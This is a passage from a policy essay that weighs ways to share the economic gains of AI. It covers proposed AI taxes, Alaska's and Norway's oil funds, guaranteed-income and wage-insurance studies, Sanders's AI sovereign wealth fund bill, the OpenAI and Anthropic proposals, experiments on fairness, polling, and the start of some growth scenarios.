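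If a company sells its tokens at market value, 3 percent of its revenue is more than 2 percent of the tokens' value. The token part therefore applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue they bring in, for example because the company gives many of them away in a free chatbot. In an interview quoted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that using two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

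The design goes against Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax consumers' use of AI and exempt businesses. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts would pay more for it and pass the cost on to clients, some of whom are businesses that pass it on again. Cato Institute (2026) similarly objects that the cost of taxes on chips, electricity and data centers builds up with every stage of production. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases.

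Casar's answer, in the same interview, is that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while AI use should grow as it replaces workers. In an op-ed in The American Prospect, he gives the tax two purposes, slowing job losses and paying for new jobs. These partly conflict, since a tax that deterred automation would collect less money. At 3 percent, the tax would do little of either. An AI system that does $100 worth of a worker's job for $70 would cost $72.10 with the tax. The tax would stop automation only where AI was barely cheaper than people, which is what Acemoglu and his co-authors want from an automation tax. But it would also apply to AI that helps people do their jobs, and their argument doesn't justify taxing that.

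Every $100 billion of taxable revenue would bring in $3 billion, enough to fund 40,000 new jobs if each cost $75,000 a year with benefits. By comparison, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment puts about 1.7 million Americans out of work. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, even in a recession that had nothing to do with AI. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* describes the trigger as the U-4 unemployment rate, which includes people who have given up looking for work.

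Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a further problem because there may be no seller to tax. According to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company that runs such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Tax officials would have to work out why a company had fewer employees, and a firm that cut its workforce by not hiring would be hard to detect.

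Few tax experts favor a special AI tax. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect one to do far less than its supporters hope, and want broader changes in how the government taxes capital. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning group, would tax large gains in wealth as they build up or when they pass to heirs. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* favors a windfall profits tax over a token tax in principle, because it would not discourage the use of AI, but warns that windfalls are hard to capture and substantial revenue might be years away.

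Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner, both Democrats, want to stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of data centers, and the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants depreciation rules that treat automation and labor about equally. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low taxes on investment, argues that singling out data centers would push them overseas and that taxing the resulting profits would capture the gains better.

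## Evidence on cash transfers and shared ownership

A government that taxed AI would still have to decide how to pay out the money, and whether to tax companies every year or own part of them. Alaska and Norway have shared oil wealth with their people for decades, and researchers have run trials that paid people cash every month.

### Oil money in Alaska and Norway

Alaska's state government owns the land under its largest oil fields, so oil companies pay it royalties. Under a 1976 amendment to the state constitution, at least a quarter of those royalties go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings.

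*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed the same path before Alaska's dividend began in 1982. The dividend had no effect on the percentage of people with jobs, but it raised the percentage working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably cut their hours, while dividend spending created jobs in shops, restaurants and other local businesses. Employment held up better in those businesses than in industries that sell outside the state, which supports this explanation. But Alaska is only one state, and its economy was swinging with the price of oil when the payments began.

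The dividend also reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans, or 2 to 3 percent of the population, above the federal poverty line each year.

The size of Alaska's payment depends on politics as well as on the fund. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-time supplement for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a US Senate bill that cites Alaska as a precedent. The fund grew over those years and now holds more than $89 billion. State law lets the legislature withdraw about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, which would be roughly $6,000 per resident, and the legislature chose to spend most of that on public services. Alaska has no state income tax, so residents still benefit, but a family that relied on the check lost about 70 percent of it in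 three years.

Norway's government taxes oil profits at 78 percent, owns stakes in many oil fields and puts the revenue into a fund worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. The fund pays residents no dividend, but the government may spend about 3 percent of its value in a typical year to help pay for pensions, health care and other services. Texas and New Mexico also use their funds for public services, mainly education (Fortune, 2026).

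Norway's fund also limits its own power. It invests only abroad, holds shares in thousands of companies and may not own more than 10 percent of any listed company's voting shares. Nvidia and Microsoft are among its largest holdings, so it already profits from AI, but it controls neither company.

### A thousand dollars a month

Alaska's dividend is too small to live on. OpenResearch, a nonprofit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tested a much larger payment. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low household incomes, averaging about $30,000, so the payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

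*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes, Alexander Bartik, David Broockman and Sarah Miller, 2024) reports that people who received cash transfers were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force than the comparison group, and worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar of transfer, the household earned at least 21 cents less. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, although one hope for basic income is that it lets people hold out for them.

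In companion studies, the researchers found that recipients' measured spending rose by about $310 a month, mostly on food, rent and transportation. Recipients also gave more money to friends and relatives. They saved and borrowed more, so their net worth did not clearly change. Stress fell and access to food improved in the first year, but both effects had faded by the second. The researchers found no improvement in physical health, even though recipients spent more on medical care.

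These results are more modest than supporters of basic income had hoped. They show little sign of bias in favor of the payments, though Altman's funding could have caused it.

Other payments have had different effects. A German trial gave 122 people 1,200 euros a month for three years, and they worked as much as the comparison group, though a trial that small could easily miss a drop of an hour or so. Since 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has divided half of its casino's profits equally among its members, at first about $4,000 a year each. Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) found that parents did not work less and that children from the poorest families had about one more year of schooling by age 21. In contrast, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found that American lottery winners earned about 50 cents less for each dollar of unearned income. Someone whose payments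 end after three years has more reason to keep a job than someone whose lottery prize can last for life.

A trial with 1,000 people is too small to change local rents or wages, and donors paid for this one. A national program would need taxes, which would also affect how much people work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year, roughly half of what all American taxes now raise. The trial also took place when employers were eager to hire. If AI greatly reduced the demand for workers, a drop of an hour or two of work a week would matter much less, because fewer employers would want those hours. None of these studies could observe what people do with cash when there is little work available.

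### Wage insurance

When people lose a job and take a lower-paid one, wage insurance temporarily covers part of the drop in pay. The United States had a version for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade and whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000 a year. It covered half of the drop, up to $10,000 in total over two years. A bookkeeper whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would have received $10,000 in the first year and nothing after that.

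*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compares workers just above the age limit for the insurance with workers just below it. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned about a quarter more over the next four years, mainly because they spent less time unemployed. The researchers calculated that the program paid for itself through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s offered displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings, but full-time employment rose only slightly and temporarily.

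Congress let the American program lapse in 2022. Reviving it for people displaced by AI would cost far less than paying everyone. Paying $10,000 to each of the 1.7 million people who lose work when unemployment rises by one percentage point would cost $17 billion, compared with $340 billion for a $1,000 check to everyone.

But wage insurance works only if there is another job to take, and it can't help young people who have never had a job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

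### Sanders's bill

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the bill that cites Alaska's dividend. It would put half of the stock of large AI companies into a public fund. The bill would cover any company that took in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, or advanced robots. Each company would have to issue new shares until the US Treasury owned 50 percent. A company with 100 shares would give the Treasury 100 new ones, so an investor who had owned 10 percent would own 5 percent. The fund would receive half of each class of shares, including those that give founders extra votes.

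Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to split them, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. Microsoft's ordinary software business, for example, could not keep its stake in OpenAI.

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current share prices and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. This is consistent with a 5 percent annual payout, which would total $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people. That is about a twelfth of what OpenResearch paid per person each year.

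The table applies the same 5 percent payout to funds of different sizes.

| Fund | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5 percent of every company in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50 percent of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
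| Fund large enough to pay everyone $1,000 a month | $82 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 |

It's much less clear where the $350 billion would come from. The bill doesn't allow payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms don't make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out a total of $700 billion a year, about a sixth of the after-tax profits of all American corporations. Large listed companies usually pay dividends of a little over 1 percent of their share price. At 1.2 percent, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 per person.

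Congress would also have to approve the payments each year, as Alaska's legislature does, and it could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. If AI shares halved in price, the maximum payment would halve too. Sanders's office points out that the companies, not the government, would bear such losses, and the Treasury would indeed have paid nothing for its shares.

The bill has one sponsor and no recorded action since it was referred to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

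### Investment, control and risk

A tax on existing shares can't undo investments that companies have already made. But the Sanders tax would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. For every share it sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would have to give the fund another for free.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first transfer, so the fund and the private owners have $50 billion each. It raises $10 billion by selling new shares and spends the money on a data center that adds $10 billion to the company's value. The company is now worth $110 billion. The fund still owns half, or $55 billion, and the new investors have shares worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves $45 billion for the original private owners, who have lost $5 billion. They break even only if the data center adds $20 billion, twice what it cost.

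Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting their profits, because neither requires new shares. But young AI companies have little or no profit and rely on selling shares. OpenAI had raised $110 billion in a private funding round by April 2026. Investors would also pay less for a start-up's shares if they expected it to pass the $200 million threshold and give up half its stock.

Norway's tax on oil profits is higher, at 78 percent, but companies still drill there because they can deduct what they invest. In effect, the state pays most of the cost of a new well and takes the same percentage of the profit. Sanders's fund would take half the gain from new investment without paying any of the cost. Congress could fix this by limiting the tax to existing shares, or by having the fund pay for its half of any new ones, though the fund would then need money to invest.

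Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them overseas. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if the same shareholders kept a majority, or if it were still run mainly from the United States and did substantial business there. This rule would apply to existing companies but not to new ones founded in another country.

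Sanders justifies the transfer by arguing that companies built AI from humanity's collective writing, art and research. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, objects that Norway and Alaska funded their systems from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders's argument fits companies that train models on other people's work better than companies that make chips or own data centers. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $426 billion, so most of the $7 trillion would probably have to come from chipmakers, data center owners and the AI divisions of large technology firms.

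Sanders also wants the public to control AI as well as profit from it. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. Their mandate would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors could not be sued for putting these goals ahead of profit.

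The goals can conflict with the payments. Blocking a product that would replace a million call-center workers, for example, would protect their jobs but reduce everybody's dividend. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress, according to Fortune (2026). To limit that risk, the bill would require the commission to publish its votes and forbid it to coordinate competing companies. Nonvoting shares would reduce the risk further, but they would defeat one of Sanders's two purposes.

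The fund would also depend on a single industry. One advantage is that it would pay most when AI companies were doing well, which may also be when AI replaces the most workers. But if competition made AI cheap, the firms that use it could keep the profits from replacing workers while shares in the firms that make it fell. William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create suggests this could happen. A fund that owned shares across the whole stock market, as Norway's does worldwide, would collect some of the gain either way.

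### OpenAI's offer and the Trump administration

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, proposed a broader fund. The government would manage this Public Wealth Fund, and AI companies would provide some of the initial money. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI also suggested taxing automated labor, and raising unemployment benefits and wage insurance automatically when measures of job loss pass set levels. Tech Policy Press criticized the paper for being vague about how the fund would work. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing grant recipients.

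In early July, the *Financial Times* reported a more specific offer. OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, and Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund modeled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its stake alone would pay each American only the $6 a year shown in the table above. One idea is to put the shares in Trump accounts, savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Split among roughly 70 million children, the same payout would be about $30 a year each.

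The Decoder reported that the talks were still "conceptual" after more than a year, and a deal might need an act of Congress. No other lab had publicly agreed to join. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake as of July 6.

President Trump has been open to the idea. In June he told reporters that the public could become "a partner" in AI companies and that he would soon meet with the companies to discuss it. He had ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, and his administration has since taken stakes in Intel and in steel and rare earth companies. But DeHaven points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one. A stake held by the Treasury would therefore benefit the public only if Congress or the administration decided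 to share the proceeds.

DeHaven's main worry is that the federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, so it can't be neutral if it also owns shares in them. The offer came just after Washington delayed the release of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) implies that if the government had already owned 5 percent of OpenAI, each month's delay might have lowered the value of its own shares. The government has this conflict with every company that pays corporate tax, but it is stronger when the government owns shares in one developer and not in its rivals. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the labs would remove the favoritism, but the government would still have a reason to regulate the whole industry leniently.

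OpenAI has a lot to gain from reaching an agreement before its planned sale of shares to the public, and giving up 5 percent would be far cheaper for its owners than giving up 50 percent. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby), Sebastian Mallaby suggests that Altman may also want Trump's friendship, public support or government contracts. The offer could still benefit the public, but these motives are a reason to examine its terms as well as its aim.

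### Anthropic's unemployment levels

In June 2026 Anthropic published Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which links the government's response to the unemployment rate.

| US unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Wider eligibility for capital accounts and permission for them to hold stakes in AI companies; wage insurance; training grants; easier occupational licensing; incentives for firms to keep and retrain staff |
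| About 10 percent | Larger unemployment benefits; help for the hardest-hit industries and with basic needs; incentives for firms to replace workers gradually |
| Unprecedented | New taxes; possibly a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or other ways of sharing ownership |

Anthropic is least certain about the last level. American unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933, 10 percent in 2009 and 14.8 percent in April 2020, so "unprecedented" could mean a catastrophe by any past standard. In an essay with the same title, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on funding, writing that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income.

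The capital accounts would start at the mildest level, but they grow slowly. The government puts $1,000 into a Trump account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, that would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. Anthropic notes that the accounts can hold only index funds, not a stake in AI companies. Index funds do own Nvidia, Microsoft and the other listed technology companies, so the restriction mainly keeps out private firms like Anthropic itself. Allowing shares in private firms would give children access to gains that only wealthy investors can get now, and would give the firms a new group of buyers.

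Waiting for unemployment to rise saves money if the losses never come, and it avoids designing a basic income for a crisis nobody can yet describe. But unemployment is a poor measure of who is gaining from AI, because it leaves out displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs and young people who stop looking for work. In September 2026 it was 4.1 percent, below Anthropic's first level, while labor's share of income was at a record low. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says governments should also watch wages, labor force participation and labor's share of income, but it still defines its three levels by unemployment.

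The framework also requires little of AI companies now. Anthropic promised $350 million of its own money, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for early-career fellowships. That is about a dollar for each American and less than 0.1 percent of the company's February valuation. New taxes on the industry would come only at the third level, after mass unemployment. By then, if the models of wealth concentration are right, the owners of AI would be richer and better able to resist those taxes. This is an argument for giving the public shares early, before they become too valuable for companies to give away.

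## Surveys and experiments on what people think is fair

A government can keep a tax only while enough voters tolerate it, and an employer who pays less than the staff think fair risks strikes, resignations and careless work. Public opinion therefore limits how far governments and employers can change how AI's gains are divided, though it limits some methods much more than others.

In 1986, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported on telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver about what people consider fair pay. One question described a company earning a small profit in a town with high unemployment. With no inflation, 62 percent of people thought it unfair for the company to cut wages by 7 percent. With inflation at 12 percent, only 22 percent thought a 5 percent raise unfair, though workers would lose nearly as much buying power. In another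 question, 83 percent objected when a shop cut an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because similar workers nearby now earned $7. But if the employee left, 73 percent accepted hiring a replacement at $7.

An employer who wants to keep the gains from AI will probably meet less protest by giving small raises and lowering starting pay than by cutting current workers' wages. Apollo and IESE found slower raises and lower starting pay for juniors in American jobs and firms exposed to AI.

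### Dividing other people's earnings

People who say a division is fair may only mean that it suits them, so economists ask bystanders to divide money between strangers. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, recruited 1,334 people on an online labor market to do small tasks and matched their work in pairs. In each pair, one worker provisionally earned $6 and the other nothing. A group of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, representative of their countries by age, sex and region, each decided how to pay one real pair.

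The researchers told some bystanders that a lottery had picked the winner and others that the more productive worker had won. A third group also heard that a lottery had decided, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar they gave the loser.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split the money equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split it equally after a lottery, when sharing was costly | 58.1% | 76.0% |
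| Split it equally when the more productive worker had won | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Average Gini coefficient of the payments, all three groups | 0.43 | 0.24 |

When $6 is split between two workers, a Gini coefficient of 0.43 means about $4.30 for one and $1.70 for the other, and 0.24 means about $3.70 and $2.30. Norwegian conservatives chose more equal payments than American non-conservatives did, with average coefficients of 0.32 and 0.40 respectively.

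People in both countries accepted much more inequality when it came from merit than when it came from luck, and the increase was similar in size. The countries differed mainly in how many people ignored the source of the inequality. An estimated 29 percent of Americans let the winner keep everything even when a lottery had decided who won, compared with 14 percent of Norwegians. About 36 percent of Norwegians split the money equally even when one worker had done better, compared with 15 percent of Americans. The largest group in each country, 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians, accepted inequality from merit but not from luck.

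These choices involved a few dollars, and unlike taxpayers, the workers never learned what they had provisionally earned, so none of them felt that money had been taken from them. Still, bystanders who left more inequality in place were more likely to say that society should not try to equalize incomes, so the choices probably reflect political views too.

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, repeated the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. On average, people again accepted inequality from merit more readily than inequality from luck. But most people in China and India opposed taking away what someone had won by chance, according to a press release on the study (AlphaGalileo, *Luck or merit?*). Worldwide, people thought the inequality around them came more from luck than from merit. These beliefs and views of fairness helped explain why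 some governments redistribute more than others, and the cost of redistribution mattered less.

Economists who debate capital taxes worry mostly about economic harm, such as lost investment. Voters may care more about whether the people paying the tax deserved their money.

### Whether AI's gains look earned

An engineer who gets a raise for improving a model resembles the productive worker in the experiment, and a landowner whose field turns out to be the best site for a data center resembles the lottery winner. Many of the largest gains are somewhere in between. An early employee of an AI company may have worked hard, but so did people at start-ups that failed. Losses can also look like bad luck, as when a translator spends twenty years learning a skill that software then performs for almost nothing.

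Senator Sanders's claim that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective work is partly an argument that their owners didn't earn all of the gain. In the American experiment, the share of people who split the money equally was 38 percentage points higher after a lottery than after a productivity contest. If that carried over to politics, persuading voters that AI fortunes come from luck could win more support for a tax than proving that it would cost little.

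Vesely and Amaris (2025), in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, asked 750 people to choose between income distributions in different scenarios. When AI was a possible cause of the initial income gap, people preferred somewhat more equal incomes. Vesely and Amaris call the shift "not dramatic" and see no need to rebuild redistributive policy because of it. The choices were hypothetical and did not affect anyone's pay.

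AI can also make merit harder to judge within a single job. Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*, designed a version of the bystander experiment in which workers either count zeros in a grid or write a short children's story, some with a chatbot. The bystander learns which worker relied more on AI, then divides the money. They predicted that bystanders would treat AI as an ordinary tool when workers count zeros but as a form of cheating when they write stories. If they are right, a designer who doubles her output with AI could face more resentment than a clerk who does the same.

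### Fear of automation and support for redistribution

Most experiments have found that making people more worried about their jobs does little to increase support for higher benefits paid for by the people who gain from new technology, even though workers who fear for their jobs seem to have a good reason to want such policies.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments and found that telling people about workplace automation did not raise their support for policies that would prepare workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Participants also kept their views against immigration and trade after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). In *Misattributed blame*, Nicole Wu argues that workers threatened by automation often blame globalization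 and so demand policies that do little to help them.

People also seem to object less to losing work to a machine than to losing it to workers abroad. PoliSciData's *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing* describes research on how people weigh jobs against lower prices. The research found that voters preferred AI to moving work abroad.

Some workers who worry about new technology would rather slow it down than be compensated for it. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, a 2022 article by Aina Gallego and co-authors, used survey data from Spain, where most workers thought new technology was good for the workplace. The worried minority wanted to slow innovation, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation. In a 2025 study, Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of the workers' own occupation.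 The videos changed support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Telling people that AI will soon cause job losses makes little difference to the policies they support. For UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that the losses would come by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The warnings raised concern about unemployment but not support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Shorter timelines generally had no more effect than longer ones. With roughly 600 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a change of three or four percentage points, but it rules out a large one.

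Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), reaching 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. Support for redistribution, defined here as a minimum wage, a basic income, lower taxes on labor or higher unemployment benefits, rose by at most about 4 points in any country. It also rose after the optimistic statement, so thinking about AI may itself have caused the increase. The effects on policy views were about twice as large among people who answered questions about the statement accurately. But when the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about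 two months later, the effects had disappeared.

Not all studies have found the same result. Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh found that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and plan to join a union. Naked Capitalism republished their column on the finding as *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023).

The effect of information may depend on what people already believe. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation and jobs, which reduced their concerns. It also shifted the policies they wanted, but in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs, so a small average effect can result from larger changes that cancel out.

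Many of the people most exposed to AI expect to gain from it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, found that workers in more exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution and left-wing parties. Their views could change if their pay fell, which experiments can't test because they only describe losses to participants.

### What the polls ask

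In 2026 Americans were suspicious of AI and wanted the government to do something. Lichtenberg reports several polls.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Seven in ten oppose a data center in their own area |
| Politico, July 2026 | 16 percent think data centers benefit both their area and the country; about 60 percent think they cost more than they give back |
| Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group | Nearly three quarters want the government to act on job losses caused by AI |
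| Pew Research Center | 57 percent think AI's risks outweigh its benefits |

None of these results concerns a tax on AI companies, a public stake in them or a basic income. People could take "act on job losses" to mean retraining or a ban, and the phrase doesn't mention cost. An earlier survey cited in GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* found that about half of Americans expected AI to increase inequality and polarization, and that about two thirds wanted the government to prevent job losses. Those figures don't show how many would pay higher taxes to prevent them.

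Pollsters usually describe a basic income as about $1,000 a month from the federal government for every adult citizen, "whether or not they work". That wording appears in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people rate AI answers on disputed issues. The wording draws attention to people who choose not to work and leaves out the cost, which would be about $2.8 trillion a year. When Pew asked Americans the question in 2020, 45 percent were in favor and 54 percent against. The Public Policy Institute of California used the same words in 2024, but introduced the idea as one of several policies that could improve Californians' economic well-being, which probably makes it sound better.

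Opinion also depends on who pays. In a now dated 2017 survey, Gallup asked Americans about a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, and 48 percent supported it. Among those supporters, about 80 percent thought companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46 percent were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. Even if companies are taxed, they can pass some of the cost on to the public through lower wages or higher prices.

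The way surveys group answers can change their headline results. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 46 percent of people found AI "intriguing/exciting", but only 16 percent were excited. *What is Work For?* (2026), which surveyed 6,224 people in several countries, counts workers as facing a high threat even if they think it only "somewhat likely" that AI will replace their job within ten years. GovAI's finding that 46 percent of young Americans expect to lose their jobs to AI within five years also includes people who answered "somewhat likely".

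In Battiston and colleagues' survey, the same people answered differently depending on the form of the question. When they had to estimate how AI would change the number of jobs, 66 percent predicted a fall. When they described the future of work in their own words, 37 percent gave a pessimistic answer, and about 30 percent said they didn't know or gave an answer the researchers couldn't classify. Many people seem to have an opinion about AI and jobs mainly when a survey requires one. Respondents' commitment was also weak, since 43 percent said they would sign a petition about AI but about 3 percent did.

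### Whether opinion becomes policy

Dynan and colleagues note that larger health programs and refundable tax credits, which pay out even to families that owe no income tax, reduced income inequality in the United States. The tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and the benefit cuts of 2025 increased it.

Public opinion explains little of this pattern. In December 2017, Gallup found that 29 percent of Americans approved of that year's tax bill. In June 2025, the health research group KFF found that 64 percent had an unfavorable view of the bill that became that year's tax and benefit law. The Affordable Care Act, which expanded health insurance for people with low incomes, was also unpopular. In a CNN poll days before the House passed it in March 2010, 59 percent opposed it and 39 percent favored it, although 13 percent of all respondents opposed it because it wasn't liberal enough. In each case, the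 party in power passed what its own leaders and supporters wanted.

Voters may defend benefits more strongly once they receive them. The Affordable Care Act became more popular over time, and Congress failed to repeal it in 2017. Dynan and colleagues suggest that services open to everyone, such as preschool or job training, might attract wider support than benefits reserved for the poor. They also point out that there is little public support for higher taxes or lower benefits, even though real median personal income is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago. Voters may therefore not become more willing to share if AI makes the economy richer.

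Another explanation for the weak link is that politicians listen mostly to the rich. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions that pollsters had put to Americans between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that a fifth of well-off people favored, and about 45 percent of those that four fifths favored. Once they allowed for the views of the well-off and of interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes made almost no difference.

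J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that the middle class and the well-off wanted the same outcome on about 90 percent of the questions. On the other 185, the well-off got their way 53 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the middle class, though those disagreements included many economic questions. "Well-off" here means someone at the 90th percentile of income, such as a successful dentist, so neither study measures the influence of billionaires.

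The evidence from Europe is also mixed. Studies of Germany, the Netherlands and Norway found that policy followed the preferences of the affluent more closely than those of the poor, even though campaign donations matter much less there. But in comparisons between countries, the preferences of people with low incomes predict the amount of redistribution better than those of people with high incomes.

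AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Spending doesn't guarantee success. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on his 2020 presidential campaign and won only American Samoa. Money may have more influence over the details of a tax law, which few voters follow, than over whether a well-known candidate wins.

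Battiston and colleagues found that AI hardly featured in the main parties' programs or their leaders' Facebook posts in the three countries they studied. They suggest that parties saw little to gain from an issue on which most people held moderate views and nobody knew who would lose. Data centers, at least, have since become a political issue in the United States. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and that New York passed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers in July. Opponents could object to a specific building and contest its local permit, whereas a tax on AI profits needs a majority in Congress.

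## Scenarios, forecasts and the limits of predicting from growth

A legislature that wants to share AI's gains has to act before anyone knows how large they will be. Economists can offer it scenarios, which work out the consequences of an assumed future, and forecasts, which state what someone expects to happen. Both usually start with how much AI will speed up economic growth, which is a poor guide to who gains.

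### Four scenarios for the United States

Dynan and colleagues start from the Congressional Budget Office's projections for the next 30 years, in which total factor productivity in businesses outside farming grows 1.1 percent a year. They then assume larger effects from AI than the projections do and estimate what happens to the federal budget if Congress changes nothing. They decline to put probabilities on the results.

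| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Extra GDP after 30 years | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, compared with CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tide | 0.5 points | 16% | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | 16% | None | The top fifth, as pay and capital income | 49 points lower |
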